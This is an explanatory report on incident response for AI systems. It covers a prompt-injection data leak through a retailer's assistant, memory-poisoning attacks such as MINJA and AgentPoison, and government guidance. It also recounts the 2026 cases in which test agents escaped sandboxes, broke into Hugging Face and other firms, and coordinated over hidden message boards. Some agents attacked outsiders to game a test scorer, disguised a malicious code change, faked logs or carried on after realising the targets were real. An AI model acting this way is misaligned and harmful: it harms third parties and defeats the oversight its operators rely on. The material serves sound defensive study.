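Responders to an ordinary leak often change passwords and restore systems from backup. In this case, the attacker never had a password, and restoring from backup could make matters worse. Any copy of the retailer's document index made after the conversation contains the forum page, so the assistant might find the hidden instruction in the restored index even with web search switched off.

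The team therefore has to trace the page through the system. It deletes the saved copy and rebuilds the index by recomputing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that let the assistant search by meaning. It also checks the assistant's memory for notes written after reading the page, and looks for other conversations in which the assistant retrieved the page.

The assistant will still follow the next hidden instruction unless the retailer changes something more basic. CoSAI tells teams to remove the underlying weakness and then try to reproduce the attack. The retailer could let the assistant email only the customer in the current conversation and open only that customer's orders. These limits would hold even if an injection succeeded, whereas a filter for the forum's wording would fail against an injection worded differently. Testers need to repeat the attack many times because results vary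 between runs.

CoSAI recommends restoring the service in stages, under closer monitoring and with the approval of senior managers. Lambros's point about governance evidence applies at this stage. A patched server's new version number shows that someone applied the repair, but when the retailer changes an assistant's permissions and prompt, it needs a record of what changed, which tests the new version passed and who approved its return. Without that record, the retailer would struggle to convince a regulator or its own board that the assistant was safe to switch back on.

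Lambros calls the material investigators need to replay an incident a "reproducibility envelope". For the retailer, it would have to include the model version and settings, the retailer's standing instructions to the assistant, the customer's message, the forum page and every reply from a tool. CoSAI adds the raw output, since the model may not produce it again from the same input. A conventional team images the disk after the alarm, but by then the forum page may have changed and the developer may have replaced the model.

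### How the playbooks are built

CoSAI describes its six sample playbooks as CACAO playbooks. CACAO is an OASIS format for playbooks that security software can read and run. Each playbook is a chain of steps, and a step can carry out an action, test a condition to choose the next step, or call another playbook. An action can contain a command for a machine or an instruction for a person. Authors can sign a playbook digitally and withdraw old versions, which helps organisations that exchange playbooks.

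The playbook that fits the retailer's case starts with a scanner, which searches users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates. If the scanner finds nothing, the playbook ends. Otherwise the next step depends on the source of the injection:

- If a user typed it, the team suspends the session and a person reviews the conversation.
- If it came from the web, the team checks the retrieved document more strictly, lowers its ranking or removes it.
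- If it was in the agent's configuration, the team takes the agent offline.

Each branch then alerts the security team and records the event.

This playbook would serve the retailer poorly. A newly worded attack could pass the scanner and end the playbook at its first decision, which makes it particularly weak against novel attacks. Even if the scanner worked, the web branch would deal with the forum page but not with the assistant's permission to send email. That branch also has no step for finding out which records left the company or for telling the customers. CoSAI covers these matters elsewhere in the framework, so a team that had read the whole document would do better than one that followed only the playbook.

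The missing steps appear in the sample playbook for stolen cloud credentials, which follows the pattern of the 2019 Capital One breach. In that breach, an attacker made one of the bank's servers request temporary credentials from its cloud provider, then used them to copy the data of more than 106 million people. Under the playbook, responders isolate the server and cancel the credentials, then work out what the attacker took and notify regulators and customers.

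The other four playbooks deal with poisoning. One checks training data for anomalies. Another covers false tags on items in a document index, which an attacker can use to push a rival's products down a shop's recommendations. In the research behind this playbook, hiding popular items was easier than promoting obscure ones, and standard relevance measures did not reveal the attack.

Two more playbooks cover attacks on an agent's memory. In the first attack, MINJA, someone with no special access asks the agent carefully worded questions. The agent writes false reasoning in reply and stores it, then retrieves it as an example to follow when another user asks about the same subject. In one demonstration, fabricated reasoning attached to a patient's identifier led a medical agent to give the wrong grounds for treatment. Ending the attacker's session doesn't remove the false entry from memory,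 so responders have to find and delete it. The last playbook covers a related attack, AgentPoison, in which poisoned entries in a memory or index take effect when a particular trigger phrase appears.

The six sample playbooks from CoSAI (2025) are less ready for use than it suggested when it announced that they were "immediately usable by security operations teams". Only the playbook for training data contains commands. The other five use a playbook type and a kind of decision step that are missing from the framework's own summary of the CACAO format, so software built for that format might well reject them. These five are better read as flowcharts that a firm can turn into its own procedures. CoSAI also gives no sample playbook for model theft or "rogue agentic AI", although both are in its catalogue of incident types.

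### Observability and controllability

The approach book that Japan's AI Safety Institute published in January 2026 is more general and offers two criteria for judging whether an organisation could respond at all. Observability is the extent to which people can monitor an AI system's data flows, internal state and grounds for decisions in real time. It corresponds to detection and analysis. Controllability is the extent to which people can limit the effects of the system's behaviour as the situation requires. It corresponds to containment, eradication and recovery. The institute intends the two criteria to extend SP 800-61 without replacing the existing procedures.

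Together the criteria give four positions. If the retailer logs every tool call but cannot withdraw the assistant's mail permission, it can watch the leak but do little about it, which the institute calls "limited control". If it can switch the assistant off but keeps no useful logs, it has "limited observation" and will tend to shut down too much. If it has neither ability, it is in an "unmanaged situation". With both, it could cut off email within minutes and leave the rest of the service running.

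This test is useful because a firm can apply it before an incident and because it reveals unbalanced spending. For example, a retailer that buys more monitoring gains little if nobody can act on the alerts. But the criteria do not specify how much of either ability is enough, and full observability is not possible while nobody can work out a model's reasons from its weights.

The institute also envisions an AI "incident judge" that would infer the causes of an incident and decide how to limit it. This could help when an agent acts faster than people can. But the judge would have to read the attacker's text as evidence, which would expose it to the danger CoSAI describes for forensic tools.

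### NIST's planned revision

NIST Internal Report 8621, which summarises the May workshop, includes three of Lambros's four points: telemetry from the reasoning layer, containment by authorization, and the difficulty of reproducing an incident. Because the report draws on the workshop's presentations, the inclusion of these points shows interest in them but is not separate evidence for them.

According to ExecutiveGov, participants also said that model developers, resellers and cloud companies may hold the technical records a customer needs, and may be the only ones able to make a repair, a problem CoSAI treats only briefly. Participants therefore wanted contracts to include audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and commitments to supply evidence. A firm that rents its model has to negotiate these clauses before an incident, and they could matter more to it than any playbook. Participants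 also warned that automated attacks may move faster than human responders.

NIST plans to divide its update of SP 800-61 in two, according to MeriTalk. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The split follows the two workstreams that Raunak and Cihon proposed in May.

The retailer's case belongs in Part A because an attacker caused it. US agencies take the same view in their October 2026 practices for agents that act without instruction, which, according to National Law Review, treat anything an agent does because of a prompt injection as instructed. But responders may not know at first whether an attacker was involved. Until someone finds the hidden text, an assistant that has mailed out 300 customer records looks the same either way, so the two parts will need a common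 set of opening steps.

NIST also intends to examine its guides to log management (SP 800-92) and sharing threat information (SP 800-150), and to set up a community where organisations can exchange lessons. It has set no deadlines for this work, so responders will depend on documents such as CoSAI's for some time.

### Evidence that the playbooks work

There is little evidence that any of this guidance improves outcomes. CoSAI's case studies mostly cover attacks that researchers demonstrated, including attacks on ChatGPT, agents' memories and document indexes. They give good reason to prepare for such attacks, but they do not measure whether a team with a playbook contains an attack sooner or loses less data. The Japanese institute labels its examples of expected benefits "illustrative future scenarios".

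Saul comes closest to a direct observation. He says the AWS customers who respond fastest to AI incidents had better control of credentials, logs in place and containment decisions made in advance, rather than more tools or bigger teams. His team sees many incidents, so the remark carries some weight, but he gives no figures, and well-prepared customers may differ from the others in ways he does not mention. When CISA's keys leaked, the agency lost time because it had no playbook. This also suggests that preparation speeds up response, but it is a single case and did not involve AI.

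Adopting a security framework is not enough to protect an organization. Capital One had formally adopted NIST's Cybersecurity Framework before its 2019 breach. The bank had logs of the intrusion, but nobody acted on them, and it learned of the theft from an outsider. CoSAI attributes the failure to controls that the bank had accepted on paper but did not enforce.

An organisation could run a better test fairly easily by staging the retailer's leak for several response teams, giving only some of them the playbook, and comparing how long each team took to cut off the assistant's email and how many of the stolen records it identified. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of a single hazard in a similar way, by running agents with and without it. CoSAI already recommends quarterly tabletop exercises and technical drills with measured response times, so firms that follow its advice will collect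 some of these figures anyway.

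## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the guidance that followed

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, had to respond to a break-in by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Its staff had never handled an intrusion like it. The agents had left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's live systems while looking for ways to get a passing score on ExploitGym, a test that measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company. For nine days after the break-in began, neither company knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

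### Timeline of the two responses

The dates below come mainly from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published in August. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to agents that are passing messages to one another; the test continues |
| 5 to 7 July | | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuild it and resume testing |
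| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into live systems; staff cut off their access on 13 July | Nobody notices the attack |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion, source unknown | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | A new alert arrives at 12:03; staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Confirms that its evidence matches OpenAI's | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files |
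| 21 July | | Announces that its models were involved |
| 23 to 29 July | Publishes a detailed technical timeline | Shuts down the family of models responsible |
| 26 August | | Publishes its technical report, on the same day as the outside reviewers |

### How long the incident lasted

Published accounts of the incident's length range from a weekend to three months because they count from different events. Hugging Face described an intruder moving through its systems over a weekend, which agrees with OpenAI's dates of 11 to 13 July, as 11 July was a Saturday. The outside review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concentrates on 7 to 13 July because the test runs that led to the attack began on 7 July. OpenAI set the review's formal scope to start on 26 June to include earlier activity. OpenAI's table of key events goes back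 to 20 April, when an agent first stored a file of its own on an internal service.

Both companies also revised details of their accounts over the summer, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face's later forensic timeline, which Dubach summarises, starts at 02:28 on 9 July, when the agents were still working through other companies' services. The agents entered Hugging Face's live systems two days later.

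The agents spent about two days inside Hugging Face. OpenAI's table puts the first leak of internal settings at 04:38 on 11 July and the last listed theft of data at 00:54 on 13 July, 44 hours later. OpenAI's side of the incident lasted much longer. Its staff had seen signs of trouble in late May and were still finding affected models on 29 July. An incident record that covers only the two days would omit most of the time in which anyone could have prevented the break-in.

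Hugging Face had far less time to react. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on a single machine to administrator-level control in several parts of the network in under 13 hours. Most of that time was during the night between Saturday and Sunday.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of these alerts exposed the intrusion. The logs contained more than 17,000 actions. Staff used their own AI agents to analyze all of them, reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours, while such work usually takes days.

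Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. The advice is sound, and METR's reviewers later had the same problem when they used an OpenAI model to study the attack. OpenAI had to switch off the filters for them. It has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

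The logs showed what the intruder did, but not its instructions, its reasoning or who was running it. Hugging Face recognised the work of an autonomous agent system, apparently built on a tool for security research. On 16 July it still did not know which model was involved. It considered two possibilities, a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both explanations assumed a hostile operator, and Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

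This mistaken assumption did little to hinder containment. Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and advised users to replace their own access tokens. A company would do the same after any break-in, which supports the practitioners who saw little new in the incident. Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. But it could not stop the agents at their source, and six days after it shut them out, related agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

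### Warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to act before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were passing messages through an internal software service. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

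Late on 4 July the service failed under the agents' activity. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, started a rebuilt version and reported the weakness to the vendor. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July.

By conventional standards, this was a competent response to a compromised server, but OpenAI repaired the server without changing the agents' reasons to look for a way out. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Its on-call staff had found the board eight days earlier, but the information had not reached those leaders.

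Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. "Failed to act" is a fairer description of 27 June than "missed", because the monitoring tool worked and the responders understood much of what they saw.

OpenAI has since changed how it makes such decisions. When its monitors raise a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert counted as severe, staff would have been expected to pause the test of 27 June under this rule, because the activity was real. OpenAI is also writing a protocol that defines severity levels, names the teams that must take part, and specifies who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. OpenAI explains that agents' behaviour does not always fit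 its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. METR did not check this estimate. Even if it is correct, better detection would not have been enough on 27 June, when people had received an alert and decided to carry on.

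### How the companies found the connection

OpenAI was acting as a possible victim when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. An alert on 19 July reported unusual activity by accounts linked to an internal service but did not point to Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and began to clean up. They also found that the agents had been keeping files in a user's account on an outside storage service, and preserved those files before removing them from public view.

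On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account, which meant the two teams had been investigating a single incident.

Neither team had enough evidence alone to connect the two events. Hugging Face had a server name that pointed towards OpenAI, but it knew nothing about the tests, and it is unclear when its staff recognised the name. OpenAI had a set of credentials but could not tell that they had been stolen in the break-in Hugging Face had announced. The connection would also have been harder to find if OpenAI's staff had deleted the agents' files, which would have been a natural way to clean up.

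OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it called "pre-release". In August OpenAI described the second model as an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. According to Dubach, OpenAI also clarified that Astra, its next flagship, was not involved. Dubach defends such corrections if they are dated, because readers can then see what each organisation knew at the time.

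Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to the police, and that the case will probably raise questions about liability and disclosure standards.

### Containment at the source

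Five and a half hours passed between the alert of 19 July and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys, from one of OpenAI's internal stores. Early on 20 July, responders shut down six programs the agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. Later that day, OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs and initially cut off all research workloads of this type from outside networks.

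Finding all the relevant models took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. It moved the copies it kept into restricted storage.

Stopping individual agents would have achieved little, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Ending only the original agents' sessions would not have dealt with that material or the other models able to use it.

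### What the outside reviewers established

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the review with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which record agents' actions and reasoning. They also had a copy of the main message board. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

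OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each meant to work alone. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research prototype and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The review also changed the explanation of why the attack happened. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that the models had searched Hugging Face for answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, as ExploitGym's developers estimate is the case for 30% to 40% of the targets. The agents had already worked out how to produce a passing answer, but they held it back because they believed the scorer would check how they had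 obtained it. They attacked another company partly to get around this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. But METR reports that in one case an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description, which METR calls plainly deceptive. METR's account is better evidence of intent because METR could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

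Several uncertainties remain. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, all of them small experiments that the reviewers found easy to spot. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of servers that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out.

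The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the reviewers delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where the text notes otherwise. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting reviewers influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

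The review's largest limit is its scope, which excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs, the earlier episodes in training, and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. METR therefore provides independent evidence about what the agents did, but almost none about how well people responded. Readers depend on OpenAI and Hugging Face for that information. Proposals for an independent investigation board are meant to fill this gap in independent evidence.

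Other organisations began to draw lessons before any of these findings were available. The Cloud Security Alliance released its post-mortem on 27 July, after hundreds of security chiefs had reviewed it. That was soon enough to help other firms prepare, but a month before anyone outside OpenAI could read that hundreds of agents had cooperated.

### The ten Key Practices and their definitions

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. This voluntary guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. ExecutiveGov reports that it builds on NIST's May workshop and the 2025 AI Action Plan, so it was not purely a reaction to the summer's events. But many of its recommendations address problems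 that OpenAI and METR had encountered in July and August.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits set by their operator. These limits, which may be explicit or implicit, define the task or keep it under human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A near miss is an event that came close to being a control incident.

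National Law Review distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which the system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as in July, when the same event was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical machinery without permission, contact outsiders or carry out unauthorised financial transactions.

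The definitions help classify the events that led up to the break-in. On 8 May an agent tried and failed to get round its network restrictions to fetch a missing file, which looks like a near miss. The takeover of an internal service, which OpenAI discovered on 5 July, was a control incident, although it harmed nobody outside the company. The message passing found on 27 June is harder to classify because it depends on whether communication between agents that were supposed to be isolated counts as "significant". If OpenAI had already used these terms, its on-call staff would at least have had to consider that question.

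It is also harder to say whether agents were "uninstructed" when they act in groups. METR notes that agents on the message board received requests and assignments from one another, which they may have treated as instructions. But the definition covers "one or more" agents, so the better reading is that "uninstructed" applies to the group as a whole, and OpenAI had not instructed the group to attack anyone.

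The first four practices for operators cover preparation and detection: restricting what agents can reach, assessing risks before each run, monitoring agents at several levels and protecting the monitors from interference.

### Evidence

The agencies ask organisations to preserve any model weights, training checkpoints, agent environments and logs that an investigation needs. The logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant and complete enough to reconstruct what each agent did and how it reasoned.

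METR's work shows why the exact time of each action is worth keeping. Its transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and finished, but not when it took each action. The reviewers had to estimate those times to work out which agent acted first, and they tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

Organisations should also keep records of actions and tool calls that the system rejected. After OpenAI rebuilt its internal service on 6 July, the service refused three attempts to reach outside addresses. Records of these refusals would suggest to an investigator that something was still trying to get out, although someone checking the repair might have taken them as proof that it worked.

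Another recommendation is to have people verify the key facts and to cross-check any AI analysis with models from a different family than the one that caused the incident. Hugging Face had done the latter with GLM-5.2, but only because the commercial models refused to analyze its logs. METR had used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was from the same family as the agents under investigation. It found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that the model's first summary of the malicious code change failed to make the deception clear. A model from another developer might do the same, but it would have less in common with those agents.

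Preserving so much material worsens the conflict with privacy. National Law Review advises companies to resolve this conflict before an incident occurs. The preserved weights are also a working copy of a model that has already broken out once, so they need their own protection.

### Shutdown and restart

During the response, organisations should automatically shut down the agents involved, pause similar agents, and look for signs that the paused agents also breached their limits. They should cancel any credentials the agents obtained and remove whatever the agents left behind, including hidden channels of communication. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor failures as well as agent failures. Without a working monitor, the operator can't tell whether the agents are staying within their limits.

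Practice 7 covers restarting agents after an incident. An organisation should rebuild from verified versions of the model, software and tool settings, and repair or report every weakness the agent exploited. It should then confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. Finally, it should record the decision to restart and the remaining risk. Senior leaders must be satisfied with that risk before agents run again.

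OpenAI had done part of this in early July. It rebuilt the service, closed the known weakness and reported it to the vendor, but agents got out again within about a day of the restart. Replaying the earlier incident might not have prevented this, because the agents found a separate, previously unknown weakness. A team that only replays the last attack can pass its test and still be unprepared for a different one. The agencies partly address this elsewhere by recommending that people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them, with AI systems doing so only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. Before a restart, this kind of open-ended test is probably more useful than a replay.

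The practice also includes "training-safe recovery", for incidents that happen during training. Training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. If a model earns its score by breaking out and the developer continues training from that point, the model may become more likely to break out again. If the developer penalises only the breakouts that a monitor catches, the model may learn to avoid the monitor. The agencies ask for recovery procedures that avoid both outcomes.

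OpenAI reports that the research agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had been trained while an earlier one was in use. This gives some reason to take the concern seriously, but it does not show that training caused the behaviour, since agents given the same impossible tasks might have come up with the idea on their own.

### Notification

The last three practices concern affected parties, government and the public. An organisation should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, even if the agents used those systems only to reach another target. In July that would have included the user of the outside storage service, the cloud company Modal, and the Modal customer whose application the agents took over. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Modal's chief technology officer said that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the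 internet and that Modal's own platform remained secure. Modal and its customer would have needed separate notices from OpenAI because they needed different information.

The agencies also want laboratories to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. Hugging Face could reconstruct the agents' actions from its own logs, but only OpenAI had a record of their reasoning. With the transcripts, Hugging Face could have searched directly for what the agents had planned to do next and anything they had left in place.

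When reporting to government, organisations should first meet their legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They can then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST's centre for AI standards (CAISSI) and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, since an account of the compromised systems alone would leave out the cause. The agencies recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

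OpenAI's conduct after 20 July compares well with this advice. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public a day later. Its response in May was weaker. On 26 May, its agents used leaked tokens belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but if it had warned Hugging Face at the time, Hugging Face would have known that OpenAI's agents could reach its platform and use other people's credentials there. OpenAI's team had noticed forbidden internet access around then, but it may not have known which sites the agents reached. A duty to notify does little for victims until the laboratory investigates thoroughly enough to identify them, which has taken months at several laboratories.

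Lawyers may also slow the sharing of information. National Law Review notes that the document does not address legal privilege, which can protect an investigation from disclosure in court, and suggests that lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. OpenAI retained CrowdStrike, its outside security firm, to assist its lawyers, and still published a long report. A more cautious company might use the same arrangement to withhold the timelines and transcripts that the agencies want it to share.

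### The objection on behalf of victims

In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Mitiga's co-founder and chief operating officer argues that the practices serve the laboratories and neglect the organisations their agents attack. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 cases that four laboratories disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those victims was training or testing an agent at the time. He praises the document as a first joint government attempt but thinks it has large gaps.

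The agencies' definition of "control incident" excludes actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. Most companies use agents that someone else built, and prompt injection is one of the main ways such agents go wrong. For evidence, the agencies list layers to monitor that include the model, its supporting software, the host machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts in a customer's systems. The agencies also tell a laboratory to cancel the credentials under its own control, which leaves victims to find and cancel the rest.

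He therefore recommends that companies give each agent its own limited and revocable credentials, keep logs where agents cannot alter them, and check an agent's account of its actions. He also warns that companies often delete logs after 90 days, which may be before a laboratory contacts them. Mitiga sells detection and response services for cloud systems, so he has a commercial interest in persuading companies to monitor accounts and cloud logs. The advice is still reasonable, and the faked records in METR's transcripts are a good reason to prefer the receiving system's log to the agent's own.

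The best reply is that the agencies never meant this document to cover everything. MeriTalk reports that NIST had planned it as a separate publication on agents that exceed their task during training and testing, alongside the update of SP 800-61. Prompt injection belongs in that update because it involves an attacker. A control incident has no attacker to block. The developer has to find out why its model broke the rules, and may have to change how it trains the model.

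Hugging Face's experience also suggests that guidance for laboratories can help victims more than another checklist for the victims themselves. Hugging Face contained the break-in with ordinary methods and without knowing its source. It lacked information that only OpenAI held, and the notification practices would require a laboratory that follows them to provide such information. ExecutiveGov notes that the agencies refer readers to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting access tokens, but a reference is weaker than a recommendation to monitor the tokens.

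This reply answers the complaint about scope better than the one about the definition. As with the retailer's leaking assistant, responders may not know at first whether an attacker is involved. On 16 July Hugging Face had every reason to think that a hostile operator was directing the agents, and on 19 July OpenAI's responders could not yet have ruled out an injected instruction. If a laboratory waited to find out before applying the practices, it would lose the hours in which shutting down agents and preserving evidence help most. NIST could fix this by adding one sentence that tells operators to treat any serious breach by an agent as a control incident until they find an attacker. Victims of prompt injection would still have to wait for the update to SP 800-61.

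## Similar failures at several laboratories, and the delay in disclosing them

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its test records for similar incidents, and found that its models had broken into three real organisations, with the earliest cases dating from April. Within two weeks OpenAI and Meta had reported further break-ins during tests run by the same outside company, and Google confirmed three more in September. On 5 August Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about AI, created an "accidental-cyberattacks" tag to track the cases.

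### Four laboratories and one testing company

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests how well AI models can hack. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information called the flag. The exercises that went wrong were supposed to run without internet access, and the models from Anthropic and OpenAI were told so. A misconfiguration left the connection open, so the models could reach real companies.

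The dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a post by OpenAI (2026), and two press reports, Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* and The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

| Laboratory | What its models broke into, and when | How the laboratory found out | Public disclosure | Stated cause |
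|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, from April | Its own review, 24 July | 30 July | A misunderstanding with Irregular left internet access open |
| OpenAI | One website; OpenAI gave no date | Notice from Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | Misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | One outside service; Meta gave no date | Notice from Irregular, late July | 5 August | Misconfiguration by Irregular |
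| Google | Three companies, in May | Notice from Irregular, late July | 18 September | The same issue, according to Irregular |

Irregular says that the cases at all four laboratories had a single cause. Much of the evidence for this is Irregular's own word, but OpenAI adds that Irregular told it of related incidents at other laboratories "from the same testing environment". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also each describe a fictional target that happened to share its name with a real company or website. None of them says whether it was the same company each time. If it was, models from three laboratories attacked one firm, and there were fewer victims than the table suggests.

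Irregular published a post-mortem on 14 August that gave no total number of incidents, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of wording that made several compromises sound like one. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, but Mint's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* notes that he has disclosed few technical details. Irregular could be right about the cause even if there were several compromises, because one misconfiguration can lead to many break-ins.

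The Hugging Face break-in does not belong to this group. OpenAI describes it as separate from the Irregular incident, as does Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026), although the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) links Irregular to it. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas the models in Irregular's tests used a connection that was already open.

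Another case from late July had yet another cause. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. It identified 19 events in which models exceeded the test's scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view, and tried to make a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. Martin reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online personas, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to its developers.

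### What the models did with the open connection

Anthropic has published the most detail. In four test runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company of the same name on the internet and attacked that company instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually identified the system as real but continued the attack.

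Mythos 5 found instructions for a fictional company's new developers to install a software package that did not exist, so it wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, from which Mythos 5 stole credentials and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

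In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Google's account is much shorter. In one of three cases Gemini guessed a password, and in the other two it found credentials in public code repositories. Google says the model stopped each time. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts this with Claude, which "did not stop itself", though that is true of two of Anthropic's three models. Meta disclosed even less. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) notes that Meta's statement named neither the model nor the victim, although Griffin and Metz identify the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

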